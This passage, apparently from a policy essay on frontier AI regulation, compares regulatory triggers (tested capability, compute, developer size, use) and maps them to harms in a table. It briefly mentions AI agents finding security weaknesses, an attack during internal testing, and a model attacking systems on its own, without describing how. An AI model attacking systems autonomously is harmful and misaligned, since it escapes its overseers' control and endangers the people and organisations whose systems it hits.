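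The two sides disagree mainly about whether defences near the point of use can keep up. For phishing, they have a fair chance, because email services already filter billions of messages and can adapt to better-written ones. A hospital that has to fix every weakness an AI agent could find with 15 hours of searching is in a much worse position. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. That is sensible advice, but open models trail closed ones by only a few months, and many organisations will need longer than that. For attacks of this kind, delaying access to the capability can give defenders time they couldn't get any other way.

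*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules that target large developers over rules that target particular models or uses. The argument fits dangers that arise from how a company works, such as poor security or risky experiments with unreleased models. The attack on Hugging Face is an example, because it happened during internal testing, before any customer had access. A threshold based on company size can require a developer to report such an incident even if the model involved falls below a compute threshold.

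Each trigger therefore suits different harms:

| Harm | Suitable trigger | What the trigger leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on well-defended networks; biological weapons | Tested capability, with compute as a first filter | Who is a defender or a legitimate researcher |
| A model attacking systems on its own | Tested capability | Whether the tests drew out its full ability |
| Weak security or unsafe internal testing at a big developer | Size of the developer | Small developers with powerful models |
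| Unfair hiring or lending | Use | What part the output played in the decision |
| Influence operations and fraud | Use, found by monitoring after release | Private copies that nobody monitors |
| Sexual images of people who did not consent | Foreseeable output and adequate safeguards, as in the EU ban | Whether the person consented |

Some cases do not fit neatly into any one row. A fraudster who uses an ordinary model to write to 50 people is a matter for the police and the email services, but a model that could find victims, imitate their relatives' voices and collect the money without help might justify its own capability threshold. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude such a model unless the losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars. A lawmaker could set a much lower figure, but would then have to decide how the developer should treat a bank that wants to use the same abilities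 to train staff to recognise fraud.
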